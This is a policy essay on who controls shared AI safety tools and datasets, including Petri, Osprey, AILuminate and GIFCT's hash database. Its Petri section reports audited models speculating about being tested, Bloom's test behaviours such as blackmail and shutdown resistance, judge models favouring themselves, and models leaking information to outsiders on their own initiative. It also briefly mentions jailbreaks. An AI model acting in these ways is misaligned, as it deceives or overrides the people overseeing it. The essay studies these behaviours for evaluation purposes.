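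ROOST has created three bodies that might spread control more widely. Its board of directors, formed in late 2025, guides its mission and long-term governance. The board gained three members in 2026, including Maria Ressa, a Nobel laureate who runs the news site Rappler. A Technical Design Committee, introduced alongside the first plan for new tools, provides engineering expertise. The ROOST Model Community brings together safety models from different developers. It is unclear whether the founding companies have any say over who joins the board or the committee, which matters more for control than how distinguished the members are.

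The model community reduces dependence on any one company. ROOST and OpenAI worked together for months before releasing gpt-oss-safeguard, which OpenAI describes as part of its own safety system. The community has since added Mistral's Shieldstral, which checks both text and images, and Musubi's PolicyLM, a much smaller model that reads a policy and gives a score between 0 and 1 for each of several categories. Roblox contributed models that look for serious risks in large numbers of chats and for personal information. A platform unhappy with OpenAI's model can try one of these without rewriting its policy from scratch.

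The platform would find it much harder to repair OpenAI's model than Osprey. It can correct a line of Osprey's code and keep everything else, but fixing an error in a model's weights may require further training, which could introduce new mistakes. ROOST can collect complaints about gpt-oss-safeguard and help people write better policies, but a substantially better version of the model would most likely have to come from OpenAI.

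| Tool | Who chooses the decision-makers | Who can change the official version | What still depends on the original maker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inspect | The UK government, through AISI; Meridian has a part too | The maintainers, though anyone can publish an extension | Public funding, including the contract for Inspect Evals |
| Petri | Meridian Labs, by rules its donor's announcement does not explain | Meridian's maintainers | Possibly expertise and money from Anthropic |
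| Osprey and Coop | ROOST's leadership, under its board | ROOST's maintainers | Little for platforms that run the code themselves; ROOST needs its funders |
| gpt-oss-safeguard | OpenAI | OpenAI for the weights, each platform for its policy | New versions of the model |

Anyone may fork the code of Inspect, Petri, Osprey or Coop. This protects Osprey's users well, because a platform with its own version can keep filtering messages regardless of what others do. A fork of Petri is less useful, because people run Petri partly to compare models, and scores from versions with different scenarios or judges aren't comparable. Whoever controls the best-known version of Petri therefore still has a good deal of influence.

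### When a company's test grades the company's own model

Petri's first results show why it matters who made it. Anthropic ran 111 scenarios on 14 leading models, and its own Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the best overall score for misaligned behaviour, about 0.15 on a scale from 0 to 1 where lower is better. OpenAI's GPT-5 was just behind. GPT-4o, the Chinese model Kimi K2 and two of Google's Gemini models scored between about 0.42 and 0.44. These models are now old, but developers still use Petri in the same way, and Anthropic has included it in its assessment of every Claude model since Sonnet 4.5.

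The result could be accurate, but it could also favour Anthropic without any dishonesty. A company studies the faults it worries about, trains its models to avoid them, then writes a test for the same faults. Both the training and the test omit problems that nobody at the company has thought of. A rival that had worked on different problems would look worse, even if its models were equally safe overall.

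Anthropic acknowledged that 111 scenarios were too few to explore many unusual cases and that its measurements were provisional. It also warned that Sonnet 4.5 often speculated about whether it was being tested, which made comparisons harder. These limitations are serious for a ranking but matter less for individual transcripts, because a conversation in which a model deceives its user is worth investigating no matter who wrote the scenario.

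The origin of a forum filter matters in a different way. If OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard wrongly blocks a pupil's message, the pupil suffers and the platform can see the mistake, but the error doesn't make OpenAI's chatbots look safer than Google's. A conflict of interest could still arise if a platform used the filter to compare competing chatbots' output. The questions about Petri would then apply here too.

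### Does a nonprofit owner make the results neutral?

Anthropic expects that no AI lab will control Petri once Meridian runs it, and that people across the industry will therefore regard its results as "neutral and credible". After the move, Anthropic can no longer remove a scenario from the official version by itself because Claude does badly on it. But a nonprofit can have the same blind spots as the company that gave it the tool, or depend on that company for money.

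Funding is the easiest of these to check, if the nonprofit publishes its accounts. If Anthropic supplied most of Meridian's budget, Meridian's staff would have a reason to avoid offending it, even if nobody asked them to. A mixture of funders would help, although money from several AI companies could still discourage tests that embarrass the whole industry. AISI doesn't sell a model, so Inspect's funding is less of a concern here, but a government has its own priorities and can change them.

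Formal control of a tool is of little use without staff who understand it. Petri's designers at Anthropic know it well, and Anthropic uses it on every new Claude model, so Anthropic's researchers will probably notice many of the faults first. Refusing their help would be wasteful, but if they kept writing most of the changes and Meridian approved nearly all of them, the transfer would have changed little in practice. An open-source project's public history usually shows who proposed and accepted each change, so outsiders can track this over time.

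Any new owner would also have to judge which behaviours to test. Meridian Labs' *Petri Bloom*, the documentation for the combined tool, lists 21 built-in behaviours. Most, such as blackmail, flattery and resistance to shutdown, would interest any developer. One is whether a model avoids voicing concern about AI safety to people who say they do research at Anthropic. This is reasonable for Anthropic to investigate, but an odd priority for a test of Gemini. Users can write their own behaviours, and a neutral steward would want other developers, regulators and independent researchers to contribute to the standard list.

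Even when people agree on a scenario, they may disagree about the right response. In one set of tests, Anthropic placed models inside fictional organisations and hid evidence of wrongdoing among the organisations' documents. Some models tried to report the organisation to outsiders, occasionally when the supposed offence was harmless, such as dumping clean water into the ocean. Anthropic considers such reporting generally inappropriate for current AI systems because they often misunderstand a situation and could leak private information. Someone else might think a model deserves credit for reporting real fraud. Whoever defines a single score for "misaligned behaviour" has to decide whether such reporting counts against a model, and that decision could affect the model's rank.

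The judging model is another possible source of bias. In Meridian's main example, Claude Sonnet 4.6 conducts the audit, OpenAI's GPT-5 mini is the model being tested, and Claude Opus 4.6 judges the conversation. Users can choose other models for each role, but many people start by copying an example. Bloom's list of faults includes a model favouring itself when it is supposed to judge neutrally, so the tool's designers evidently think this can happen.

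Suppose Claude and a rival behave equally well, and an impartial reader would score both 0.16. If a Claude judge were too lenient towards Claude by 0.02, it would give Claude 0.14 and the rival 0.16, and Claude would win. A bias of that size could decide a close contest like the one between Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5, but it couldn't explain the gap between 0.15 and 0.44.

Testers could check for this bias by having judges from several developers score the same transcripts, and by asking people to read a sample without knowing which model produced them. If the models ranked in the same order each time, the choice of judge would be unlikely to explain the ranking. Testers could also try different auditors, since a weaker auditor may fail to provoke a fault that a better one would find. Meridian recommends that people who report Bloom results include the complete configuration, because the tool produces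 different scenarios from different starting instructions. A critic can then repeat the test and change one thing at a time.

Most of these checks were possible before the transfer because Petri's code was already open. Open code probably does more than Meridian's nonprofit status to make a particular result credible. Nonprofit control gives outsiders a better chance of getting a correction into the official version, if Meridian listens to them. Until Meridian has a record of doing so, it is reasonable to hope that Petri is neutral, but its neutrality is not established.

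### What adoption shows

Osprey has the clearest adoption figure. According to ROOST, it processes more than 50 million events a day, or nearly 600 a second, at organisations such as the social network Bluesky. This is good evidence that the software can handle a heavy load and that at least one large platform relies on it. Few shared AI resources have passed a comparable test outside the laboratory.

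The figure counts the events Osprey processes and doesn't measure how much abuse it stops. Suppose that 50,000 of the 50 million events are abusive, and a platform's rules catch 40,000 of them. If the rules also wrongly flag one in every thousand harmless events, that adds almost 50,000 false flags. More than half of the flagged events are then harmless, and 10,000 abusive ones are missed. Osprey would still process 50 million events however good or bad the rules were. A platform would need to review samples of both flagged and unflagged events to know how well its rules work.

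ROOST has started to fill a similar gap for child protection. On 10 November 2026 it announced independent research, led by Rebecca Portnoff, into how accurately existing tools detect child sexual abuse material. The researchers plan to identify where the tools perform poorly and write a guide to evaluating them. Platforms could learn more from this than from another list of users, although some of the test material has to stay secret.

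Petri's adoption is also easier to establish than its effect. AISI used an early version when it tested Claude Sonnet 4.5, and later made Petri a major part of how it checks whether models tend to sabotage AI research. AISI has its own experts and no model to sell, so its choice to use Petri is a better recommendation than Anthropic's. But if Petri missed a kind of sabotage, Anthropic and AISI might both miss it, and their agreement would give false reassurance. AISI can reduce that risk by writing its own scenarios and using other methods.

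### The Trusted AI Commons

Public agencies with few technical staff may not know which of these tools exist or which would suit them. Governments tried to address this at the AI Impact Summit in New Delhi in February 2026, where the working group on safe and trusted AI proposed a shared repository to help countries in the Global South test and deploy AI. *For People, Planet, and Progress* (Singh, Bharadwaj and colleagues, 2026) calls it the AI Safety Commons, but the summit's declaration avoided the word "safety" and recognised a "Trusted AI Commons".

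The declaration published by India's Ministry of External Affairs (2026) describes a "voluntary and non-binding" platform that brings together technical resources, tools, benchmarks and good practices for everyone to adapt. Ninety countries, including the United States and China, endorsed the declaration, along with the European Union and the International Fund for Agricultural Development, but none of them promised to supply or maintain a tool.

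CPPR's *India AI Summit*, a commentary from an Indian policy institute, describes a separate framework, a federated repository in which different organisations can look after their own resources. India hosts a small secretariat, an informal steering group meets twice a year, and volunteers contribute material. CPPR adds that 22 countries and UNICEF endorsed the Commons and that the United States did not, but other accounts connect the 22 countries with the working group's guidance note on AI governance.

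CPPR argues that access to shared benchmarks would help a country such as Nigeria or Tanzania check a government system for fairness. This is plausible, because an agency could start from an existing test instead of paying a consultant to invent one. The agency would still need people to adapt the test to local languages and laws and to interpret the results. For instance, a benchmark built around American racial categories might miss discrimination between regions or ethnic groups in Nigeria.

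Progress after the summit was slow. IndiaAI's *Key Outcomes*, the official list of results, includes the framework, which is only a plan for a repository. In June 2026, Balaraman Ravindran, who chaired the working group, said in the podcast *Did India's AI Summit Get Safety Right?* that the organisers had begun to gather resources and expected to announce the repository soon (Singh and Ravindran, 2026). It would be hosted in India, but had not received enough money to develop its own tools. For the time being, it would make other people's work easier to find, and Ravindran hoped this would later direct research towards whatever was missing.

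Ravindran also reported that Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia supported the idea, although no companies belonged to the working group. Their support required little of them at that stage. A promise from one of them to maintain a particular test in Hausa or Tamil for five years would be more useful to an agency than general approval.

*What India's Push for Global Digital Repositories Tells Us* (Basu, 2026) describes the Commons as one of several similar Indian initiatives, including a repository of digital public infrastructure and a proposed cybersecurity portal. Basu considers their results modest so far. The initiatives let India show leadership without taking sides in disputes between larger powers, and participation comes without obligations. But a list of good practices does not provide the technology, infrastructure or money to apply them. Basu also wants such repositories to include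 criticism of the projects they present. This would be especially valuable for safety tools, because someone choosing a bias test needs to know where it failed as well as where it succeeded.

### The OECD's call for tools

The most concrete effort to collect tools for the Commons came from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body. At a summit session on 17 February, the OECD and its partners, including Mozilla, Mistral, AISI and ROOST, invited people to submit open-source tools for testing and monitoring AI, with a deadline of 31 March 2026. The selected tools would appear in the OECD's existing catalogue and help shape the Commons. The Global Partnership on AI, an international initiative that works with the OECD, listed both the call and the contribution to the Commons among its priorities in GPAI (2026).

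The catalogue has continued to grow, with new entries as late as 12 November 2026, but the entries carry no label showing which came from the call. They include a benchmark for fairness in AI tutoring, Nvidia's software for checking that its chips are genuine and a 13-point data-protection checklist for companies in Qatar. The catalogue also lists a beginner's program for finding bias in spreadsheets and a benchmark from MLCommons, an industry and academic consortium, for jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards. This variety is useful for browsing but gives an agency little help in deciding which tool is good enough for its purpose.

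Anyone can submit a tool to the OECD's *Catalogue of Tools & Metrics for Trustworthy AI*, whether or not they made it. The OECD also searches GitHub automatically for popular projects, based on how many users have marked or copied each one. The catalogue gives the cut-off as the top 1 percent in one place and the top 10 percent in another. ChatGPT assigns some of the categories, and people then review them. Popularity suggests that programmers find a project useful or interesting, but relying on it disadvantages a tool for a small language whose potential users are few or not on GitHub.

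The catalogue states that OECD staff vet submissions for accuracy and objectivity, but a disclaimer on the same page states that the tools are "not vetted or endorsed". Most likely, staff check the descriptions but don't test whether the tools work. An agency should therefore treat a listing as a lead, and run its own trial before using a tool to approve a system for hospitals or welfare offices.

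The OECD invites organisations to update their catalogue entries twice a year, during a review, and removes any entry that goes two years without an update. This clears out some abandoned projects, but AI changes a lot in two years. An entry added in October 2026 describes TrustLLM, a test presented in 2024 with a public ranking of 16 models. Its methods may still be useful, but a 2024 ranking wouldn't help anyone choose among the models of late 2026.

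An author can update a tool's entry without fixing a fault in its code, and neither the OECD nor the Trusted AI Commons can require a repair. The Commons could at least ask each contributor to state who maintains the tool, when somebody last ran it on a current model and how long its funding will last. For a tool that many agencies use, it could also arrange for a second organisation to take over if the first stops maintaining it.

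## Which shared safety resources should stay restricted?

Anyone can browse the OECD's catalogue, and most of the tools in it are just as useful when they are public, but some safety resources need restrictions. A test stops working once developers have trained models on its questions. In most countries it is a crime to possess images of child sexual abuse, even to build software that detects them. A list of accounts suspected of grooming children may include innocent people. A steward can share such a resource with a limited group, or share something derived from it, but everyone else then has to rely on work they cannot inspect.

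### Tests that publication spoils

A model that has trained on a test's questions can do well by remembering the answers. Suppose a test has 1,000 questions, and a model could answer 600 of them without having seen them. If its training text contained 300 of the questions with their answers, and it remembers them all, it gets those 300 right plus 60 percent of the other 700, for a score of 720. This can happen by accident, because people post test questions online and developers crawl the web for training text.

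The size of the effect varies by model. In 2024, researchers at Scale AI wrote more than a thousand new school mathematics problems in the style of a popular public test. Some models scored up to 8 percentage points lower on the new problems, but the leading models of the time showed little difference. Safety tests have a further weakness, because a developer can train a model to refuse the exact requests in a published test, and the model may still comply when they are reworded.

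MLCommons, the consortium behind the jailbreak benchmark in the OECD's catalogue, keeps half the prompts in its AILuminate safety benchmark private. For each language, developers can use 12,000 practice prompts while they improve a model, and MLCommons reserves another 12,000 for the official test. The prompts cover 12 hazards, including violent crime, self-harm, defamation and unqualified medical advice. Anyone can download a demonstration set of 1,200 practice prompts. MLCommons publishes results in English and French. Its website lists Chinese as available in one place and as still in development in another.

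In the official test, the model gives one reply to each prompt, and a group of specially trained models judges whether the reply breaks MLCommons' published standard. MLCommons then compares the number of violations with that of a reference system, which combines the two safest open-weight models with fewer than 15 billion parameters. The last column below shows what the grades would mean if the reference system broke the standard on 1 percent of the prompts, or 120 times.

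| Grade | Rule | Violations in 12,000 replies |
|---|---|---|
| Excellent | Under 0.1 percent of replies | Under 12 |
| Very Good | Less than half as many as the reference | 12 to 59 |
| Good | Between 0.5 and 1.5 times as many | 60 to 180 |
| Fair | More than 1.5 times as many | 181 to 360 |
| Poor | More than 3 times as many | Over 360 |

A "Good" model is about as safe as two small competing models, which may not be safe enough for a school. MLCommons' *Benchmark for general-purpose AI chat model* warns that a high grade means only that the test found no critical weakness. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) found that several leading models earned "Good" or "Very Good" under ordinary use, but all the models tested became less safe when testers tried to jailbreak them.

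MLCommons runs the official test itself and keeps the second set of prompts private. Prompts are harder to keep secret when a model runs on its developer's servers, because those servers receive every prompt. Evaluators have mostly relied on contracts and developers' promises not to keep records. *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, August 2026) describes an alternative that Google was trying with MLCommons, Singapore's AI Safety Institute and others. Google and its partners put a small Gemini model and confidential tests into a sealed computing environment, where Google could not see the prompts and the evaluators could not see the weights. This is better than relying on a promise, although the environment is a Google product.

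An outsider who doubts a grade has few options. The results page gives a support address but no appeal procedure. Outsiders could run the practice prompts, but MLCommons' *AILuminate Messaging Guidelines* forbid anyone to publish results from anything except the official test. The rule has a good reason, since a developer could otherwise train on the practice prompts and advertise the score, but it also stops critics from publishing evidence that a highly graded model does badly. Developers can also opt out. The French results page shows grades for three systems and lists three more, from xAI, Tencent and Nvidia, whose makers prohibited testing or asked MLCommons to leave out their results.

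MLCommons could let critics publish clearly labeled practice results. It could also release the private prompts whenever it retires a version of the test, so outsiders could check the old grades without compromising the new ones.

### Matching illegal images without sharing them

Unlike old test prompts, images of child sexual abuse never become safe to publish. Platforms still need to recognise them, which they do by hash matching. An analyst who is legally allowed to view an image confirms that it is illegal, and software converts it into a hash, a string of digits that identifies it. A steward distributes a list of these hashes. Each platform computes the hash of every new upload and compares it with the list, so it never needs a copy of the original image.

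A cryptographic hash changes completely if someone alters a single pixel, so it finds only exact copies. A perceptual hash changes only slightly when the picture does. PDQ, a common type, has 256 binary digits, and a platform might treat two images as the same if at most 31 digits differ. A higher limit would catch more cropped or recoloured copies, but also more innocent pictures that look similar.

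The Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), a British charity, keeps one of the main hash lists. The list held 3,224,085 hashes at the end of 2025, according to IWF's *All-time hash data*. Analysts assessed 514,831 images and videos that year and added 317,101 of them to the list. They reviewed the rest to check quality or improve the descriptions. Every platform that uses the list relies on the analysts' decisions. Some organisations require three reviewers to agree before classifying an image as illegal. *Gold Standard or Gold-Plated?*, which draws on interviews with 14 experts from seven organisations, notes that little is known about how organisations apply this rule or how voting conditions affect reliability.

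Hash matching also revealed the illegal images in LAION-5B, a list of more than five billion web links with captions from the German publisher LAION. Developers used it to train image generators such as Stable Diffusion. David Thiel of the Stanford Internet Observatory examined it in *Identifying and Eliminating CSAM in Generative ML Training Data and Models* (2023). Because Thiel could not lawfully collect and view the suspect pictures, he selected links that LAION's own software had rated very likely to be unsafe and had Microsoft's PhotoDNA service compare the images with known hashes. He then searched for similar entries and sent suspected matches to the Canadian Centre for Child Protection. Thiel identified 3,226 suspected entries, and outside organisations confirmed 1,008 of them.

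LAION took the dataset offline in December 2023 and released a cleaned version, Re-LAION-5B, in August 2024. It had compared the dataset's links with lists from the IWF, the Canadian centre and Stanford, and removed 2,236 links, including the 1,008 confirmed ones. About 5.5 billion pairs of links and captions remained. People with the old version could compare the two and delete whatever the new one lacked, but LAION could not make them do so.

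These figures are a tiny share of five billion, but the removals cover only images that somebody had already found and hashed. Platforms use image classifiers to find new ones. Outsiders can hardly check vendors' accuracy claims because they are not allowed to hold the images needed to test them. ROOST's study of detection tools is meant to address this problem but has not yet produced results. If ROOST publishes error rates for each tool while the test images stay with organisations that may lawfully hold them, the study will be a good model for auditing other restricted resources.

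### Lists that identify people

Unlike hashes, which describe files, some shared signals describe people. The Tech Coalition, an industry group that works on child safety, runs Lantern, a programme in which companies tell one another about accounts that have broken their child-safety rules. The signals can include usernames and email addresses. Sharing them helps when an offender approaches a child in a game and then moves the conversation to a messaging app, because neither company sees everything that happened.

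The same username may belong to different people on different services, though. Global Network Initiative's *Hash Databases, Due Diligence, and the Boundaries of Government Oversight* (2025) warns that sharing such signals makes misidentification more likely, and that Muslims, LGBTQ+ people and speakers of minority languages are among the most likely to suffer wrongful enforcement. Publishing the list would publicly accuse people without a hearing and let real offenders know when to change accounts.

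BSR, a nonprofit that advises companies on human rights, points out that publishing information about the Lantern programme could lead governments to press participating companies for users' data. It suggests sharing some details only with a select group and publishing the rest. That is sensible, provided that the group includes people who can look for mistakes and have no stake in the programme.

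### GIFCT and its shared database

Extremist content is the hardest case for a restricted list, because whether a file is harmful often depends on who is showing it and why. The Global Internet Forum to Counter Terrorism (GIFCT), which Facebook, Microsoft, Twitter and YouTube founded in 2017, runs a database of hashes of such content. GIFCT's *2025 Annual and Transparency Report* (2026) lists about 2.4 million hashes for some 408,000 distinct items (329,000 images, 79,000 videos and 200 texts). Hashes far outnumber items partly because people alter files to avoid detection. After a gunman streamed his attack on a supermarket in Buffalo, New York, in 2022, members added 870 visibly different items during the emergency response alone.

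Only GIFCT and member companies that have signed an information-sharing agreement can use the database. GIFCT had 39 members at the end of 2025. It lists 23 names, some with the same owner, that are connected to the database or in the process of connecting, including Facebook, YouTube, Discord, Zoom and JustPaste.it. Members add most of the entries, and GIFCT can create some too. Governments have no access.

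GIFCT publishes its rules for what may go into its hash database. At first they covered only images and videos from groups on a United Nations sanctions list. They now also cover attackers' recordings of their own violence, their manifestos and branded propaganda. Most hashes carry a label for the type of behaviour, and about three-quarters of those labels are for glorifying terrorist acts. Deciding whether a video glorifies an attack takes more judgement than deciding whether it shows one. A news report or a file of war-crimes evidence can contain exactly the same footage as a propaganda channel, and the hash will match in all three places.

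GIFCT (2022) reports that a member mistakenly added hashes for a music video that was not violent, graphic or explicit. After another company disputed two of the hashes, the member reviewed the video and removed them.

Suppose instead that a human rights group uploads footage of a massacre to document it, and company A mistakes it for propaganda and adds its hash to GIFCT's shared database. When the group posts the video on platforms B, C and D, each finds a match. GIFCT doesn't tell members what to do about a match. B's moderators watch the video and leave it up, while C and D remove it. The group appeals to C and wins. C restores the video and records its disagreement in the database, but only the company that added a hash can remove it, according to BSR's *Human Rights Assessment* (2021). The video still matches on D and on every platform that connects later. The group would have to appeal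 to each of them, probably without learning that A had caused the problem.

Nobody outside the companies knows how common such mistakes are. Members can comment on one another's entries, but only about 2 percent of the hashes had any feedback at the end of 2025. In 2022, 6 percent of the hashes with feedback drew an objection. Members don't choose at random which hashes to comment on, so GIFCT rightly warns against applying that rate to the whole database, which would give well over 100,000 bad hashes. Several members also sampled their own entries in 2022 and reported no significant errors. This is mildly reassuring, but they were checking their own work, and GIFCT could not verify the results because it has no access to the original files.

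Outside reviews have examined the database's rules more than its entries. BSR, which GIFCT commissioned, found near-consensus among the people it consulted that a third party should review the database, but no agreement on how. START, an American research centre on terrorism, later worked with GIFCT on recommendations to make the database more transparent and accurate. GIFCT planned to carry them out during 2025, according to its *Hash-Sharing Database Review*. The database chapter of its report for that year describes feedback and reviews by members, but no outside audit.

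### Safeguards that secrecy calls for

The failures above suggest what a steward should do if it keeps a resource secret. The easiest step is to publish admission rules, as MLCommons and GIFCT both do, so that a filmmaker can dispute an entry, or a model developer a grade, under the steward's own definitions. BSR also wants at least one person, ideally two, to review every hash before it enters the database, and wants GIFCT to label entries that a government suggested and publish how many there were. Without such a record, a government could use the database to suppress its critics undetected.

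The database's rules have little effect unless someone checks the entries against them. BSR describes three ways to audit the database. Companies could keep the original files for reviewers to inspect, GIFCT could store them centrally, or reviewers could compare the hashes with an existing collection of known terrorist content. The comparison is the easiest to arrange, but it can only confirm entries, because a hash that matches nothing in the collection could be either a mistake or new content. A central store would attract hackers and raise legal problems, which leaves inspection at the companies as the most promising method. Auditors could inspect a random sample, which would be far more informative than the current feedback. If they drew 1,000 of the 408,000 items and found 20 that broke the rules, they could estimate that roughly 8,000 in the whole database did.

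An appeal has to be able to change the shared entry as well as the platform's decision. BSR suggests automatically suspending a hash once a certain number of members have disputed it, until GIFCT has arranged a review. This would have helped the human rights group once a few platforms had agreed with it. Individuals should also be able to start the process, since companies have little reason to spend time on a stranger's video. For AILuminate, an equivalent would be an independent reviewer who could read the private prompts and the disputed replies, then publish a verdict without quoting them.

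Logs make it possible to investigate misuse afterwards. A steward should record who added or changed each entry, who looked at the secret material and, for a test, which developers' servers have received the prompts. If a model's score then jumps on one version of a test but not on a fresh one, investigators can start by checking who had access to the prompts. Logs can also expose misuse as it happens. The Global Network Initiative suggests preventing bulk downloads and automatically flagging unusual behaviour.

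Expiry dates are more controversial. Under GIFCT's 2022 policy, hashes generally stayed in the database even after the contributing company had deleted the original, so that new uploads could be recognised quickly. Companies often have to delete the original, and BSR cites an American law that lets them keep most such content for only 90 days. Once the original is gone, nobody can check whether the hash was correct. Some members have removed hashes they could no longer verify, but they are not required to.

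An extremist-content hash could reasonably lapse after a few years unless a second company had confirmed it or someone had matched it to a file that clearly met the criteria. Some real propaganda would then slip through until a member hashed it again. The same rule would be wrong for hashes of child abuse images, because the images do not become lawful or harmless with age. Periodically checking a sample of those hashes makes more sense. Usernames need the shortest time limits, because people change accounts and a false accusation does more damage the longer it circulates.

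### Does closed membership favour large firms?

Under all these safeguards, the steward still decides who gets access, and at GIFCT the largest companies strongly influence that decision. GIFCT's *Governance* lists Meta, Microsoft and YouTube as permanent board members, along with up to two companies that the other members elect each year. Discord and Twitch hold those seats in 2026, so the three founders still have a majority. BSR found that a few large companies also contributed most of the hashes, and some of the people it consulted feared that these companies were spreading their own speech rules to the rest of the internet.

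Access to the database also matters more to small platforms. The large companies told BSR they used it mainly as a source of tips, whereas it greatly increased the amount of content small companies removed. A company without access has to find the same videos itself. Five companies that had used the database without being members lost access in 2022, when GIFCT took over its management from Meta.

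GIFCT's defenders argue persuasively that if anyone could query the database, a propagandist could keep editing a video until it no longer matched, and then upload it everywhere. Some vetting is therefore unavoidable. The admission criteria don't mention company size. They require, among other things, a public ban on terrorist content, a way for users to report posts and appeal decisions, regular transparency reports and a commitment to human rights. These requirements protect users, and GIFCT helps applicants meet them free of charge. Three platforms published their first transparency reports in 2025 while working with it. GIFCT had offered to let the five companies that lost access keep it if they began applying for membership.

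Small companies may also pose less danger than critics expect. People familiar with these companies told BSR that they often check matches by hand because they lack the technology to remove content automatically. The Global Network Initiative is more worried because small platforms have fewer people to check matches. Both could be true of different companies, and only an audit of what members do after a match would show which is more common.

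Keeping the hashes secret justifies vetting members, but it doesn't require three founding companies to hold a majority on the board. Vetting also burdens small companies more. A transparency report is a much bigger job for a company with five employees than for TikTok, one of the seven companies that joined in 2025. A steward could give such a small company limited access while it completes the paperwork. The company would send in the hashes of new uploads and learn which ones matched, without receiving the list. The steward could cap the number of queries and watch for signs that someone was testing edited copies. This would protect the hashes about as well as full membership does, and it would let small platforms use the database before they meet the requirements for joining.

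## When does an AI capability become important enough to carry public duties?

A small platform that GIFCT turns away has to find extremist videos by itself, which is hard but rarely forces it to close. Exclusion can do more harm when the restricted resource is an AI model. In April 2026 Anthropic gave a few dozen organisations access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model that had found serious flaws in every major operating system, while everyone else had to wait. In June a US government order led the company to switch off two newer models for all its customers. Neither Anthropic nor the government department behind the order published detailed criteria beforehand.

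### Danger and dependence

An AI capability can be worrying because somebody might use it to do harm, or because too many people rely on it. People call both kinds "critical" or "systemic", but they need almost opposite treatment. If a model could help an attacker break into a water company, the obvious response is to limit who may use it. If 400 hospitals use a model to write up consultations, the obvious response is to make sure nobody can suddenly take it away.

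A systemically important capability is one whose failure, withdrawal or misuse would harm many people or institutions that cannot quickly replace it. Danger alone doesn't meet this definition. If nobody uses a dangerous model yet, its developer can withhold it, and the public loses only the benefits it might have had. Once a water company's security team depends on the model, withdrawing it also does harm.

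### A test with four questions

Four questions help to tell whether a capability has reached that point:

1. Dependence: how many people or institutions use it for work that they cannot leave undone?
2. Substitutes: how long would they need to replace it, and would the replacement be good enough?
3. Spread: if it goes wrong in one place, does it go wrong everywhere, and do other systems fail with it?
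4. Severity: how bad is the worst realistic harm, and can anyone reverse it?

The answers depend on what goes wrong. If the model in the 400 hospitals stops for a day, doctors write their own notes and go home late. If the supplier withdraws it for good, the 300 hospitals that have tested another product can switch within a week, but the other 100 need three months. A bad update could do more damage than either. Suppose each hospital produces 500 notes a day and the new version drops the word "not" from one note in 10,000. That makes 20 wrong notes a day across the country, but each hospital gets only one every 20 days on average, and staff may mistake it for a doctor's slip. Misuse is hardly a concern, because a thief gains little from a model that summarises consultations.

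These hospitals need notice before the model is withdrawn and a way to pool their error reports, but not a rule restricting who may use it. The test gives no total score, and a regulator would still have to judge how much disruption is tolerable. The supplier knows how many customers it has but not what they would do without the model, so the regulator would also have to ask the hospitals.

### How financial regulators choose critical systems

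Financial regulators have dealt with dependence on shared systems for much longer. If one bank fails, its customers can move to another, but if the system that settles payments between banks stops, even sound banks may be unable to pay one another. The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 therefore lets the Financial Stability Oversight Council, a panel of American regulators, designate certain payment, clearing and settlement systems as systemically important financial market utilities. Designation requires a two-thirds vote, and the operator can first argue its case at a hearing. In July 2012 the council designated eight, including CHIPS, which settles large payments in dollars.

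A designated utility must give its regulator 60 days' notice of any change that could materially affect its risks, and the regulator examines it every year. The Federal Reserve also requires the utilities it supervises to have a plan for resuming work within two hours of a disruption, and to have public membership conditions that are objective and based on risk. In return, a utility can hold an account at the Federal Reserve and may be able to borrow from it in an emergency.

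The European Union has extended similar thinking to technology companies. Under its Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which has applied since January 2025, the EU's financial supervisors designate suppliers that banks, insurers and investment firms could not easily do without. The first list, from November 2025, had 19 companies, including the cloud businesses of Amazon, Google and Microsoft but no specialist AI developer. Supervisors can inspect a designated supplier and penalise it for refusing to cooperate. Suppliers don't have to follow the supervisors' recommendations, but national authorities can, as a last resort, order banks to stop using a supplier that ignores them.

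The EU's AI Act has a category for general-purpose AI models "with systemic risk". The table sets its criteria beside the two financial regimes.

| Question | US financial market utilities | EU suppliers to banks | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dependence | Value of the transactions handled | Number and importance of the firms that rely on the supplier, and whether they do so for critical functions | Registered business users and end users |
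| Substitutes | Not a separate factor in the statute | Lack of real alternatives, and difficulty of moving elsewhere | Not listed |
| Spread | Exposure to members, and links to other systems | Effect of a large-scale failure across the financial sector | Part of the definition of systemic risk, as harm that can spread through products built on the model |
| Severity | Effect on critical markets and the wider financial system | Effect on the stability, continuity and quality of financial services | Mostly indirect: benchmark results, model size, training data, types of input and output, and training compute |

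DORA comes closest to covering all four questions and is the only one of the three to list substitutes as a criterion. A bank that can move its records to another cloud over a weekend is much safer than one that needs two years, even if both pay the same supplier the same amount.

### What the AI Act counts as systemic

The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model has the capabilities to be classed as a systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. A developer may argue that its model is an exception. The European Commission can also designate a model below that threshold after weighing other criteria, such as reach. The Act presumes that a model's reach gives it a high impact if at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU have access to it.

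Most of the criteria measure how capable a model is, although the word "systemic" suggests dependence. The duties also reflect this focus on capability. Developers must test these models, including by simulated attack, reduce the risks they find, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. They don't have to keep a model running, offer it on fair terms or warn customers before withdrawing it. If the 400 hospitals used a model in this category, the Act would help them with the faulty update but not with the withdrawal.

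The EU AI Act's systemic-risk category might not cover a small model that does one job in every hospital, because training it could take far less than the Act's threshold of 10^25 operations. The Commission could in principle designate the model for its reach, but the decision would be hard to defend because the Act defines systemic risk as specific to highly capable models. Regulators concerned with dependence would do better to start from the criteria in the Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) than to expand a category designed to address danger.

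### Training compute as a weakening measure

Compute appeals to lawmakers because a developer can calculate it before anyone has used the model. A common rule of thumb multiplies the number of parameters by the number of training tokens, then by six. For the largest version of Apertus 1.0, that gives 6 × 70 billion × 15 trillion, or about 6 × 10^24 operations, a little under the EU's threshold.

The number of operations used to train a model becomes a less reliable measure of its ability as training methods improve. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Anthropic's chief science officer, Kaplan (2026), published internal measurements of the company's models. According to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026), Kaplan disclosed that most Claude models released in 2026 were trained with less than 10^26 operations, including some that set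 new performance records, and credited this efficiency to rapid progress in algorithms. California's law on frontier AI, SB 53, uses 10^26 operations as its threshold, so a model could be among the best in the world and still fall below it.

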